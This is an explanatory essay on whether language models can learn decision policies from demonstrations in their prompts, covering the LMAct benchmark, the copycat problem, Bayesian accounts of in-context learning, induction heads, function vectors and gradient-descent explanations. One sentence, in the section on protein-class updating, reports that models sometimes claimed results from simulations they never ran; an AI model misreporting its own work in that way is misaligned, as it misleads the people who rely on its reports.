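# Can a language model learn a decision policy from demonstrations in its prompt, without optimising a reward?

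## Policies, demonstrations and what "without reward" means

In-context imitation gets a language model to make decisions by showing it decisions that somebody else made. A person or a program records a few attempts at a task, puts the records into the model's prompt and adds the current situation. The model continues the text, and the continuation counts as its decision. Nobody retrains the model, and the prompt contains no scores.

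*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which Google DeepMind researchers gave commercial models between zero and 512 recorded episodes of simple games and control tasks. One task uses a 12-by-12 grid with walls round the edge, where a player moves up, down, left or right to reach a target. For example, a prompt might contain three recorded routes, each from some starting square to a target, and then a new start with the player in row 2, column 7, and the target in row 6, column 2, which is four rows down and five columns to the left. The model has to supply the next move. The prompt leaves out the rules and contains only a short preamble, the recorded observations and actions, and the current situation.

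In this grid, the *state* is the positions of the player and the target. An *observation* is the part of the state the model sees, which here is all of it. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. For example, "go to the target's row first, then along to its column" is a policy, and so is choosing among the four moves with equal probability. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from it. Some authors also include rewards in the trajectory. A *demonstration* is a trajectory in the prompt that serves as an example to follow, and the *demonstrator* is the person, program or model that chose its actions.

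*Reward* is the score for a single step, and *return* is the total over the episode. In the grid, the reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so any attempt that reaches the target within the 25-move limit has a return of 1. Ruoss and colleagues used these numbers to evaluate the attempts and never showed them to the models.

In symbols, the model samples its action from π(a | D, h). D stands for the demonstrations and h for the current episode so far, up to and including the latest observation. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, so π("left" | D, h) is just the probability that it continues the prompt with "left". A program then makes the move, adds the move and the new coordinates to h, and runs the model again. D stays the same for the whole episode while h grows. (Most of the models in LMAct ran at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the likeliest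 continuation, so "sampling" there amounts to taking the top move.)

### What changes, and on what signal

Three older or related methods also produce policies and are easy to confuse with this one. They differ in what changes during learning and in what drives the change.

| Method | What changes | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | the weights | the demonstrator's recorded actions |
| Reinforcement learning | the weights | reward |
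| In-context imitation | only the prompt | the demonstrator's recorded actions |
| In-context reinforcement learning | only the prompt | rewards from past attempts |

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning with the demonstrator's action as the target. *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* (2020) adjusts the weights θ to minimise the sum of −log π_θ(a | o) over all recorded steps, where o is the observation and a is the demonstrator's action. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to raise J(π), the expected return when the policy itself acts. In-context imitation does not change θ, so clearing the prompt removes whatever the model learned from the demonstrations in it.

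In-context reinforcement learning also leaves θ alone, but the prompt fills up with the model's own past attempts and the reward each one earned, and the hope is that later attempts improve. The border with in-context imitation is partly a matter of taste. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define reinforcement learning so broadly that imitation counts as a case of it. For Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, what matters is that the model adapts through its context with fixed weights, and that context may hold demonstrations, rewards or both. The LMAct prompt even opens by telling the model that it is "a powerful reinforcement learning agent", though no reward ever follows. The narrower usage in the table is more useful when the question is about reward. (Rewards in a prompt may in any case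 do less than one would expect: Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped or deleted them and the improvement hardly changed.)

### Three standards of success

Suppose the demonstrator in the grid always moves to the target's row first, so every recorded route runs vertically and then turns once. At the new start, "down" and "left" both lie on a shortest path. A model that goes left first reaches the target in nine moves, as the demonstrator would, and earns the same return, but it has not followed the demonstrator's route. Whether it has succeeded depends on whether the standard is earning the same return or making the same moves.

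To match the demonstrator's actions, the model should give each action the same probability as the demonstrator does. The usual test is to count how often the model's choice differs from the recorded one in states from the demonstrator's own trajectories. This test is easy to run because it needs only the recorded trajectories and no environment to act in.

**Matching the return.** The model should earn as much total reward, or return, as the demonstrator when the model is the one acting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure this as the gap J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) and treat a small gap as the aim of imitation learning. An evaluator can use the reward to compute this gap, but the learner never observes the reward. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator performs well, so a model can close the gap and still perform badly. Work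 on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, often uses a stricter measure called *regret*, which is the reward lost over a run compared with always taking the best action.

**Coverage** requires the model to act well in situations that the demonstrations do not include. If all three routes run down and to the left, and the new target lies up and to the right, the prompt contains no example of moving up. "Go to the target" and "go down, then left" fit the three routes equally well, but they now call for opposite moves. A new starting square is a milder test of coverage. Ruoss and colleagues always tested on starts that were absent from the demonstrations, so a high return in LMAct already requires some coverage.

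If a model matched the demonstrator's action probabilities in every situation it could reach, it would also match the return, because both policies would produce the same distribution of trajectories. But action tests cover only the situations in the file, so they can miss large failures. For example, suppose a policy goes down on its first move and then always repeats the last action in h. The demonstrator's route in the example is down four times, then left five times. Scored against that record, the policy gets eight of nine moves right, missing only the turn. On the longest possible route in this grid, which has eighteen moves and one turn, it would get seventeen right. When the policy acts on its own, however, it goes down past row 6 to the bottom wall and pushes against it until the 25 moves run out, so its return is 0 despite its 89% agreement with the record.

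The difference is that the second test is a *closed loop*, in which each action changes what the policy observes next. In the file, the last action in h was always the demonstrator's, so the turn to the left arrived on time and the policy could go back to copying. Once the policy acts, nobody makes the turn. The policy meets situations that the records do not contain, which is an instance of *distribution shift*, and there its rule is worthless. (Small slips can also compound from step to step in a closed loop, but this policy fails without any slip.)

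Imitation researchers call this shortcut the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the name for policies that see a history and come to rely on the previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still lists it among the persistent hazards of imitation learning, with no remedy shown to carry over from one variant to another. An in-context imitator has its past actions in h at every step, so it can always take this shortcut. Ruoss and colleagues saw their models repeat actions, but keeping past actions in the prompt mostly raised the scores, so removing them is not an obvious fix.

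Driving provides less artificial examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the illustration of a network learning to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The paper also reprints results from a simulated city for two models that were identical except that one was given the car's recent path. That model had lower prediction error on held-out records (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of networks in simulation and found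 that two with identical prediction error can drive very differently.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions and found the same gap, so the weakness of earlier models does not fully explain it. Starting from frames recorded by a human driver, four of the models planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases. When the same four drove by themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they completed between 9% and 68% of the turns, even though the pass rule was laxer. WA-JEPA had both the lowest and the highest of these rates, on different simulators.

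Those are all trained policies, with the driving skill in their weights. For prompted models, the closest comparison is a control experiment in LMAct. Ruoss and colleagues put one episode in the prompt, then stepped the model through that same episode, showing it the recorded next state regardless of its answer, and counted how many of its actions matched the recorded ones. Every model except o1-mini did well. When the models had to play the Atari game Phoenix themselves, none of those tested beat a player that chose actions at random. Copying an episode from the prompt is about the easiest form of action matching, so the control mostly shows that the models could find the right line in a long prompt, and is not evidence that they had worked out the demonstrator's policy.

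### Three places where a reward can enter

"Without optimising a reward" is ambiguous, because somebody could optimise a reward at three different points before a move comes out.

Reward could enter when the model acts. The prompt might show how past moves scored, so that the model can favour those that scored well. A program around the model might try out several moves, score the results and keep the best. Or the learner might first estimate a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then maximise it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. None of this happens in the grid example, where D and h contain only positions and moves, and the model's output goes straight to the environment.

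Reward can also enter through the model's training. Moeini and colleagues divide the field by whether pretraining is supervised or uses reinforcement learning. Supervised pretraining sets the weights by maximising log π_θ(a* | s, c), the log-probability of a desired action a* given the state s and the context c, much as in behaviour cloning. Reinforcement pretraining also gives the network the context as input, but tunes the weights to increase return across many tasks. After training, both networks act with fixed weights, and their behaviour may look the same. General-purpose chat models are usually trained first to predict text and later with reinforcement learning.

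The last place a reward can enter is the making of the demonstrations, where it is easy to overlook. The Phoenix demonstrations in LMAct came from a reinforcement learning agent that had trained for 200 million steps. Ruoss and colleagues took its last 2,048 recorded episodes and kept the 256 with the highest return over the opening stretch of play. For the task of making a simulated cheetah run, they replayed the recorded actions of another reinforcement learning agent and kept the 1,000 best episodes. Foster and colleagues also trained their demonstrators for control tasks by reinforcement learning, then trained an imitator on the records. In these cases the prompt or dataset shows no reward, but every action in it is the product of extensive reward optimisation. The grid routes are optimised too, by a program that computes shortest paths.

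"Without optimising a reward" mainly describes what the model does when it acts. If the model's training and the production of the demonstrations also had to be free of reward, hardly any current system would qualify, and the answer would depend almost entirely on where the model and demonstrations came from rather than on what the model does with them. However, the absence of rewards from the prompt does not determine what the network computes. A model that reads the target's coordinates and works out the shortest path there is pursuing a goal, even though nobody gave it a score to maximise.

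### From one-shot imitation to few-shot prompting

De Haan and colleagues trace behaviour cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. For most of its history it produced one policy per task, so a network that had learned to stack blocks three high was no help in learning to stack them two high. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) moved the demonstration from the training data to the input. Its policy is π_θ(a | o, d), where d is a single demonstration of the task. This is the same as π(a | D, h), except that h contains a longer history.

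Duan and colleagues collected several demonstrations of each of many block-stacking tasks for a robot arm. Each task called for a different arrangement, such as four towers of two blocks each. At each training step they gave the network one complete demonstration and one observation from a second demonstration of the same task, and trained it to output the action recorded at that point in the second demonstration. The blocks started in different places the second time, so copying the first demonstration move for move would not work, and the network had to extract what the two had in common. Their formal set-up includes a function that scores each attempt, but training does not need it. At test time the network received one demonstration of a new task and had to carry it out from a new starting arrangement of blocks, with its weights fixed.

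Language models developed a similar ability without any such pairing. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 showed that a network trained only to predict text could pick up a task from its prompt, though not very well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and set the terms that people still use. *Zero-shot* means an instruction and no examples, *one-shot* means one example, and *few-shot* means as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, with no change to the weights. Larger models also tended to gain more from examples.

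GPT-3's examples are demonstrations only in a weak sense, because each is a question with its answer, and the answer does not affect the next question, so there is no closed loop. Putting whole trajectories into a language model's prompt came later, largely through robotics. *JEDI* (2026) defines in-context imitation learning as the term is now used in that field, where a robot policy is shown how to do a task in an unfamiliar arrangement and then does it without further training. Results vary widely. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), demonstrations in the prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on a set of manipulation tasks from 11.1% to 50.0%, while *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a test from the same year in which single demonstrations gave a language model no overall gain.

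Brown and colleagues also left open whether a few-shot prompt teaches the model a new task or only helps it recognise one from its training, and they chose their terms so as not to prejudge the answer. The same question applies when the prompt shows three routes through a grid. The model may infer this particular demonstrator's rule from the routes, or it may only use them to identify which of the many path-finding examples in its training data to continue.

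## Inferring the demonstrator from its choices

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model uses the examples in a prompt to recognise what kind of text they came from, and then continues that kind of text. In their example, a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after Marie Curie's name. GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. Its training text did include many short biographies, in which a name tends to come before a nationality and a nationality before an occupation. To predict the next word of a biography well, a model has to recognise the text as a biography. Xie and colleagues argue that the model uses the same skill to continue the list.

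In the mathematical version, every training document comes from a hidden source θ, drawn from a *prior* p(θ), which gives the frequency of each source. The source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word from each. θ sets the probabilities of the moves, so in the biography source a "name" state usually leads to a "nationality" state. A prompt consists of n examples from one source θ*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, followed by a test input. Because each example starts afresh, the prompt contains jumps that θ* would rarely make by itself, such as the one from "German" to "Gandhi".

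Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Its prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by the *posterior* p(θ | prompt), the probability of each source given the prompt. The main theorem gives a condition under which all the weight ends up on θ*. Each example provides evidence against a rival source, equal to the KL divergence between the predictions of θ* and the rival, summed over the words of the example. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it is the average log-likelihood advantage of the true source. The unnatural jumps between examples add a bounded amount of misleading evidence. If the true evidence outweighs the misleading evidence for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially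 as n grows, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Some rivals may be too similar to θ* to rule out, but they also predict similar outputs, and the extra error they cause is roughly inversely proportional to the length of an example.

The theorem also requires θ* to be one of the training sources. The separator must not point strongly to any one source, each example must begin roughly as θ* would continue after a separator, and θ* must allow every move between hidden states. The theorem covers only the top answer, so it does not guarantee a match with the demonstrator's action probabilities. For example, a demonstrator that chooses an option 60% of the time has the same top answer as one that chooses it 90% of the time.

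To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five such sources and trained small networks on them, including transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Both improved with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning disappeared when the training data came from a single source or when random transitions replaced the sources' structure. It also failed on prompts from five new sources. Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, and a 16-layer transformer scored 85%, while a 12-layer one with the same prediction loss scored 81%. If the training distribution alone determined the predictions, the two transformers should have scored the same.

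### The posterior-weighted policy

The argument carries over to decisions if demonstrators take the place of sources. Suppose that the training records come from many demonstrators, that demonstrator z turns up with prior probability p(z), and that it follows the policy π_z(a | s). For a demonstration D with situations s₁, …, sₙ and actions a₁, …, aₙ, the probability of the record is

p(D | z) = p(s₁) · ∏ π_z(aᵢ | sᵢ) · ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

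The first and last factors describe the environment, which is the same whoever acts. They cancel in Bayes' rule and leave

p(z | D) = p(z) ∏ π_z(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ_z′ p(z′) ∏ π_z′(aᵢ | sᵢ)

So a predictor can identify the demonstrator from its choices without knowing how the environment responds to them.

Training for next-token prediction charges a model −log q(a | D, s) when the recorded action is a and the model gave it probability q. As Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show for sequences in general, the average charge splits into two parts:

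E[−log q] = E[−log p] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

Here p is the true probability of the action given D and s. No model can reduce the first part. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the best predictor is p itself:

π(a | D, s) = Σ_z p(z | D) π_z(a | s)

It plays the average of the possible demonstrators' policies, weighted by their posterior. (In a longer episode, the history h takes the place of s and counts as further evidence about z.)

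For example, suppose there are two possible demonstrators, A and B, who are equally likely at first, and two options. A picks the safe option with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. The prompt shows three safe choices. A would make those choices with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the posterior probability of A is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027) ≈ 0.964. The predicted probability that the next choice is safe is 0.964 × 0.9 + 0.036 × 0.3 ≈ 0.879.

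| Safe choices seen | Posterior on A | Predicted chance of a safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.879 |

Each safe choice multiplies the odds on A by 3, and each risky choice divides them by 7. A risky fourth choice would therefore lower the posterior probability of A to 0.794 and the predicted probability of a safe next choice to 0.776.

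Feder and Urbanke ran an experiment very close to this one. They trained one small transformer on sequences from coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. On coins of the first kind, the first network should do better, because it knows that only two coins are possible. By the Bayesian calculation this knowledge is worth 2.290 bits over 256 predictions, and the measured advantage was 2.293. (Bits here measure prediction loss, and guessing a fair coin flip costs one bit.)

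### What follows from averaging

If a policy was common in training, a few examples are enough to pick it out. With equal priors, one safe choice already puts A ahead. If A accounted for only one in a thousand training records and B for the rest, it would take seven safe choices in a row to put A ahead. A rare policy therefore needs fairly few extra examples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against it. A policy with a prior of zero never gains any weight, however many examples there are.

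If the demonstrator's policy is not in the prior, the predictor settles on whichever policy in the prior best fits the choices. Suppose the records come from C, who picks the safe option 60% of the time, while the prior contains only A and B. In ten typical choices, the six safe ones multiply the odds on A by 3⁶ = 729 and the four risky ones divide them by 7⁴ = 2,401. After a hundred choices the posterior is almost entirely on B, so the predicted probability of a safe choice is 0.3. Before seeing any demonstrations, the predictor gave 0.6, which was exactly right for C, so the demonstrations made its prediction worse and more of them would not help.

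Feder and Urbanke observed this kind of lasting error in a trained transformer. Its training sequences used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that evolved independently of each other. For the test, they scrambled the labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can only fit the closest pair of independent processes, and they calculated that its loss would be 2.237 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits per symbol higher. They expect language models to show the same kind of error on text unlike their training data, however long the prompt.

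The policy is also an average of the plausible demonstrators and has no tendency towards the best of them. If the safe option pays 1 and the risky one nothing, the predictor in the example earns 0.879 per choice on average, slightly less than A. If the payoffs were the other way round, it would choose in exactly the same way, because payoffs appear nowhere in the formula. For a single choice, its expected reward always lies between those of the worst and best demonstrators it considers possible. (This holds when the model samples its action. At temperature 0 it would always play safe, which beats both demonstrators under the first set of payoffs and loses to both under the second.)

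The model averages probabilities, not the actions themselves. If it is unsure whether it is following a driver who passes obstacles on the left or one who passes on the right, it will choose a side at random rather than steer down the middle.

### When training covers many policies

How a model treats C depends on whether its prior is a list of the demonstrators in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this on regression problems simple enough that they could calculate the right answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt shows up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The transformer has to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks, trained the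 transformer only on those, and then tested it on new ones.

They compared the transformer with two exact predictors. The first averages the M training tasks, weighted by their posterior, which is the formula above with tasks in place of demonstrators. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that gives the Bayesian answer here when w could be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As M grew it moved away from that predictor, and beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000) it matched ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as possible. By then it was doing slightly worse on its training tasks than the first predictor would have done, even though training rewards accuracy on those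 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the transformer towards memorising them below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

This rules out the simplest version of the Bayesian account, in which the prior is just the list of training sources. It does not rule out Bayesian prediction in general, since ridge regression is Bayesian with a wider prior. The "non-Bayesian" in the title means only that the prior is not the list. The result may also explain why the networks of Xie and colleagues failed on new sources, since five training sources is very low diversity, though the tasks are too different to compare thresholds directly. A model that has seen enough different demonstrators might follow C after all. It is hard to say whether ordinary language models have seen enough, because it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues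 point out.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why training would settle on a solution with a higher loss as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Training favours simple solutions, and ridge regression is one short procedure, whereas memorising 20,000 tasks requires storing all of them. In the paper's model, the network's output is a posterior-weighted average of the memorising and the generalising predictor, and the weights shift during training. With three fitted parameters, the model almost perfectly predicted the outputs of transformers on regression, classification and a task of guessing the contents of an urn. This removes the need for a non-Bayesian explanation of the threshold, although an average with fitted weights is also a more flexible hypothesis than the original one. The model also accounts for why networks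 at intermediate task diversity first generalise and later memorise, which means that extra training can destroy an existing ability to handle new tasks.

### Are language models Bayesian?

Those networks were all small, and the experimenters chose their training distribution. Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian predictor must have whatever its prior is. If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, then adding data sampled from the predictor's own predictions does not change those predictions on average.

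In the two-demonstrator example, after three safe choices, the predictor gives a probability of 0.879 that the next choice is safe. If it samples a fourth choice from its own probabilities, its next prediction rises to 0.893 when that choice is safe (probability 0.879) and falls to 0.776 when it is risky (probability 0.121). The average of the two predictions, weighted by those probabilities, is still 0.879. If the average changed, the predictor would be learning from data it had invented.

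Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models a series of simulated coin flips, had them generate more, and compared their output with that of a Bayesian reference. After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. When the data were draws from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. Some models' uncertainty also shrank more slowly with new data than it should have.

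These failures rule out the claim that language models carry out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. A different prior would not change this, because with this much data all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same test results. The failures do not rule out approximate inference, for which long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. The drift may also be correctable, since *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilise a model's predictions that makes them coherent in this sense and better calibrated, without reducing accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* that transformers trained specifically to choose actions fail similar tests, even when their decisions closely track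 those of a Bayesian method.

For in-context imitation, the exchangeable items are whole episodes. The moves within a route have to stay in order, but a Bayesian imitator would act the same whichever of the three routes came first in the prompt. Language models often do react to the order of their examples, and Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, asked how much this costs. They proved that the average loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss from averaging the predictions over all orders, plus a penalty that is never negative. They then measured how far two Qwen2.5 models were from the Bayesian prediction after 256 random symbols. With two possible symbols, the models lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, the larger model doing better, and with four possible symbols 0.039 and 0.022. (They first mixed 1% of uniform guessing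 into the models' probabilities, to avoid extreme penalties.)

So sensitivity to order does not by itself show that predictions are far from Bayesian. The same experiments also count against the simpler explanation that the models just repeat the frequencies in the prompt. After three safe choices and no risky ones, a frequency counter would give the safe option a probability of 1. The Qwen models kept some probability for symbols they had not yet seen, and with few examples their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. But predicting random symbols is very different from following a policy, and a model with a small average loss can still predict badly for a particular ordering.

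Other researchers disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most of them to the prior. The models they tested started with a skewed prior about coins and updated it in a broadly Bayesian way. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors in the updating itself. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 100 flips. The smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. A bad prior should matter less as flips accumulate, so it does not easily explain this overconfidence.

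BayesBench also includes a task that comes close to inferring a demonstrator. The model sees up to 50 film ratings by a user who belongs to one of four types, with the average ratings of each type in the prompt, and has to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting the rating. The posterior-weighted policy needs both steps, first the weights p(z | D) and then the average of what the candidates would do. In these models the second step seems to be the weaker one, and telling a model to assume its own best guess about the type sometimes improved the prediction. (Samanta and colleagues gave their Bayesian reference the full distribution of ratings for each type, so some gap was inevitable.)

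Newer models make the same mistakes when they have to answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) told five models the exact probabilities governing eight invented classes of protein and asked them to update their beliefs after each experiment. Without written reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. On a harder version with no exact formula, reasoning was not enough to match it, and models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program on this version once it could execute code.

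This shows that language models can perform Bayesian updating, but it is weak support for Xie and colleagues' account, which concerns models that simply predict the next word. The protein prompts also included every probability the calculation needed, whereas a prompt made of demonstrations does not list the possible demonstrators and their policies. A reader can check the arithmetic when a model reasons in writing, but when it answers at once, outputs that match the Bayesian ones do not prove that the network computes a posterior. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge this about their own transformers.

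## What the network does with the demonstrations

Researchers have looked inside networks to find out what they compute from the examples in their prompts. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and passes it through a stack of layers. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights and adds a weighted sum of their contents to the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Information from a demonstration can reach that final token only through attention heads, and there are three main accounts of what the heads carry.

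### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head finds the earlier A, attends to the token after it and makes B more likely. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives the example of a prompt with a colon before each film review's label. At the last colon, an induction head attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons and copies information from them.

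The evidence comes mainly from removing induction heads and measuring how much worse the model performs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that small models built only from attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models of the usual design, which also have other layers, and did not test full-scale models this way. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences without their induction heads, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept a little of its ability. Removing the same number of other heads made almost no difference. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*,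 extended the test to models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues consider the result confirmation that the heads matter in those models too.

The main objection is that the effect of removing induction heads depends on what one measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared two measures in three models. Removing induction heads did more damage to the improvement in prediction that normally comes with more preceding text, whereas removing function-vector heads, described below, did more damage to accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples. Induction heads therefore help a model continue a text, but they may not be the main reason that a few-shot prompt works.

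Copying works for imitation when a situation recurs. If one of the three routes in the grid passes through the current square on its way to the same target, an induction head can supply the demonstrator's move. But the grid has thousands of combinations of player and target positions, so exact matches are rare. A head that matches only the text before each action would pick up all the recent moves, which shows what the possible moves are but not which one to make. Such a head might also contribute to the repeated actions seen in LMAct, but this is a guess because LMAct did not examine the models' internals.

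### Task vectors and function vectors

According to the second account, the network compresses the examples into a single direction in its hidden states, and that direction triggers a behaviour. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extract such a direction in four steps. Suppose the task is to name the colour of a fruit.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples ("apple: red") and average each head's output at the final token.
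2. Make spoiled prompts by shuffling the answers, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on the spoiled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how far the correct answer recovers.
4. Keep the few heads with the largest effect across tasks and add up their averages for this task.

The sum is the *function vector*. Adding it to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task without any examples. Hendel and colleagues independently found a similar effect with a simpler method. They take the whole hidden state at the end of a few-shot prompt and call it a *task vector*.

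This is causal evidence from real language models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored heads this way across 37 language tasks. The result also does not seem to depend on the search in step 3. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task differs from what would be expected from ordinary text, and finds that these differences also work as function vectors.

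However, a language model can already name the colour of an apple, so the vector only has to select an existing skill. Its success does not show that a vector can carry a rule that is new to the model. Averaging over many prompts also removes details specific to any one prompt. Yang and colleagues add that this method measures the vector's effect on the output but not how the vector produces it. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises the plain sum for giving every selected head the same weight, and instead learns a separate weight for each head.

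If demonstrations work this way, a few routes through the grid are enough to trigger "walk to the target", and further routes add little. The model may then earn the same return as the demonstrator, or a higher one, but it won't necessarily move vertically first, as the demonstrator does.

### Gradient descent on the examples

The third account has the network fit a small temporary model to the examples during the forward pass. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the weights by small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear rule y = Wx, N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and squared error, one step of size η changes W by

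ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The prediction for a new input x therefore changes by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each example contributes its remaining error, weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. Attention also computes a sum over earlier tokens, weighted by similarity. The two computations are the same if attention omits the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) wrote down parameters with which one such *linear* attention layer carries out exactly one step of gradient descent.

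For example, suppose the demonstrator doubles every number, the prompt shows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. With W starting at 0 and η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The second layer raises this to 4.5 and the third to 5.25, approaching the correct answer, 6. If the prompt shows (1, −2) and (2, −4) instead, the same weights give −3, −4.5 and −5.25.

This account matters for imitation because the mechanism can fit a new mapping from situations to actions, whereas copying requires a match in the prompt and a task vector requires a skill the model already has. When the yᵢ are the demonstrator's actions, the mechanism amounts to behaviour cloning on weights that disappear with the prompt. It minimises prediction error on those actions and uses no reward.

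The evidence is strong for small models trained on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained attention layers learned a suitable step size and a correction that made them faster than plain gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues reached a similar result with a different construction that needs several operations for one step on one example. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reviews later work showing that transformers can also carry out least squares and ridge regression. The networks of Raventós and colleagues matched ridge regression once they had seen enough tasks.

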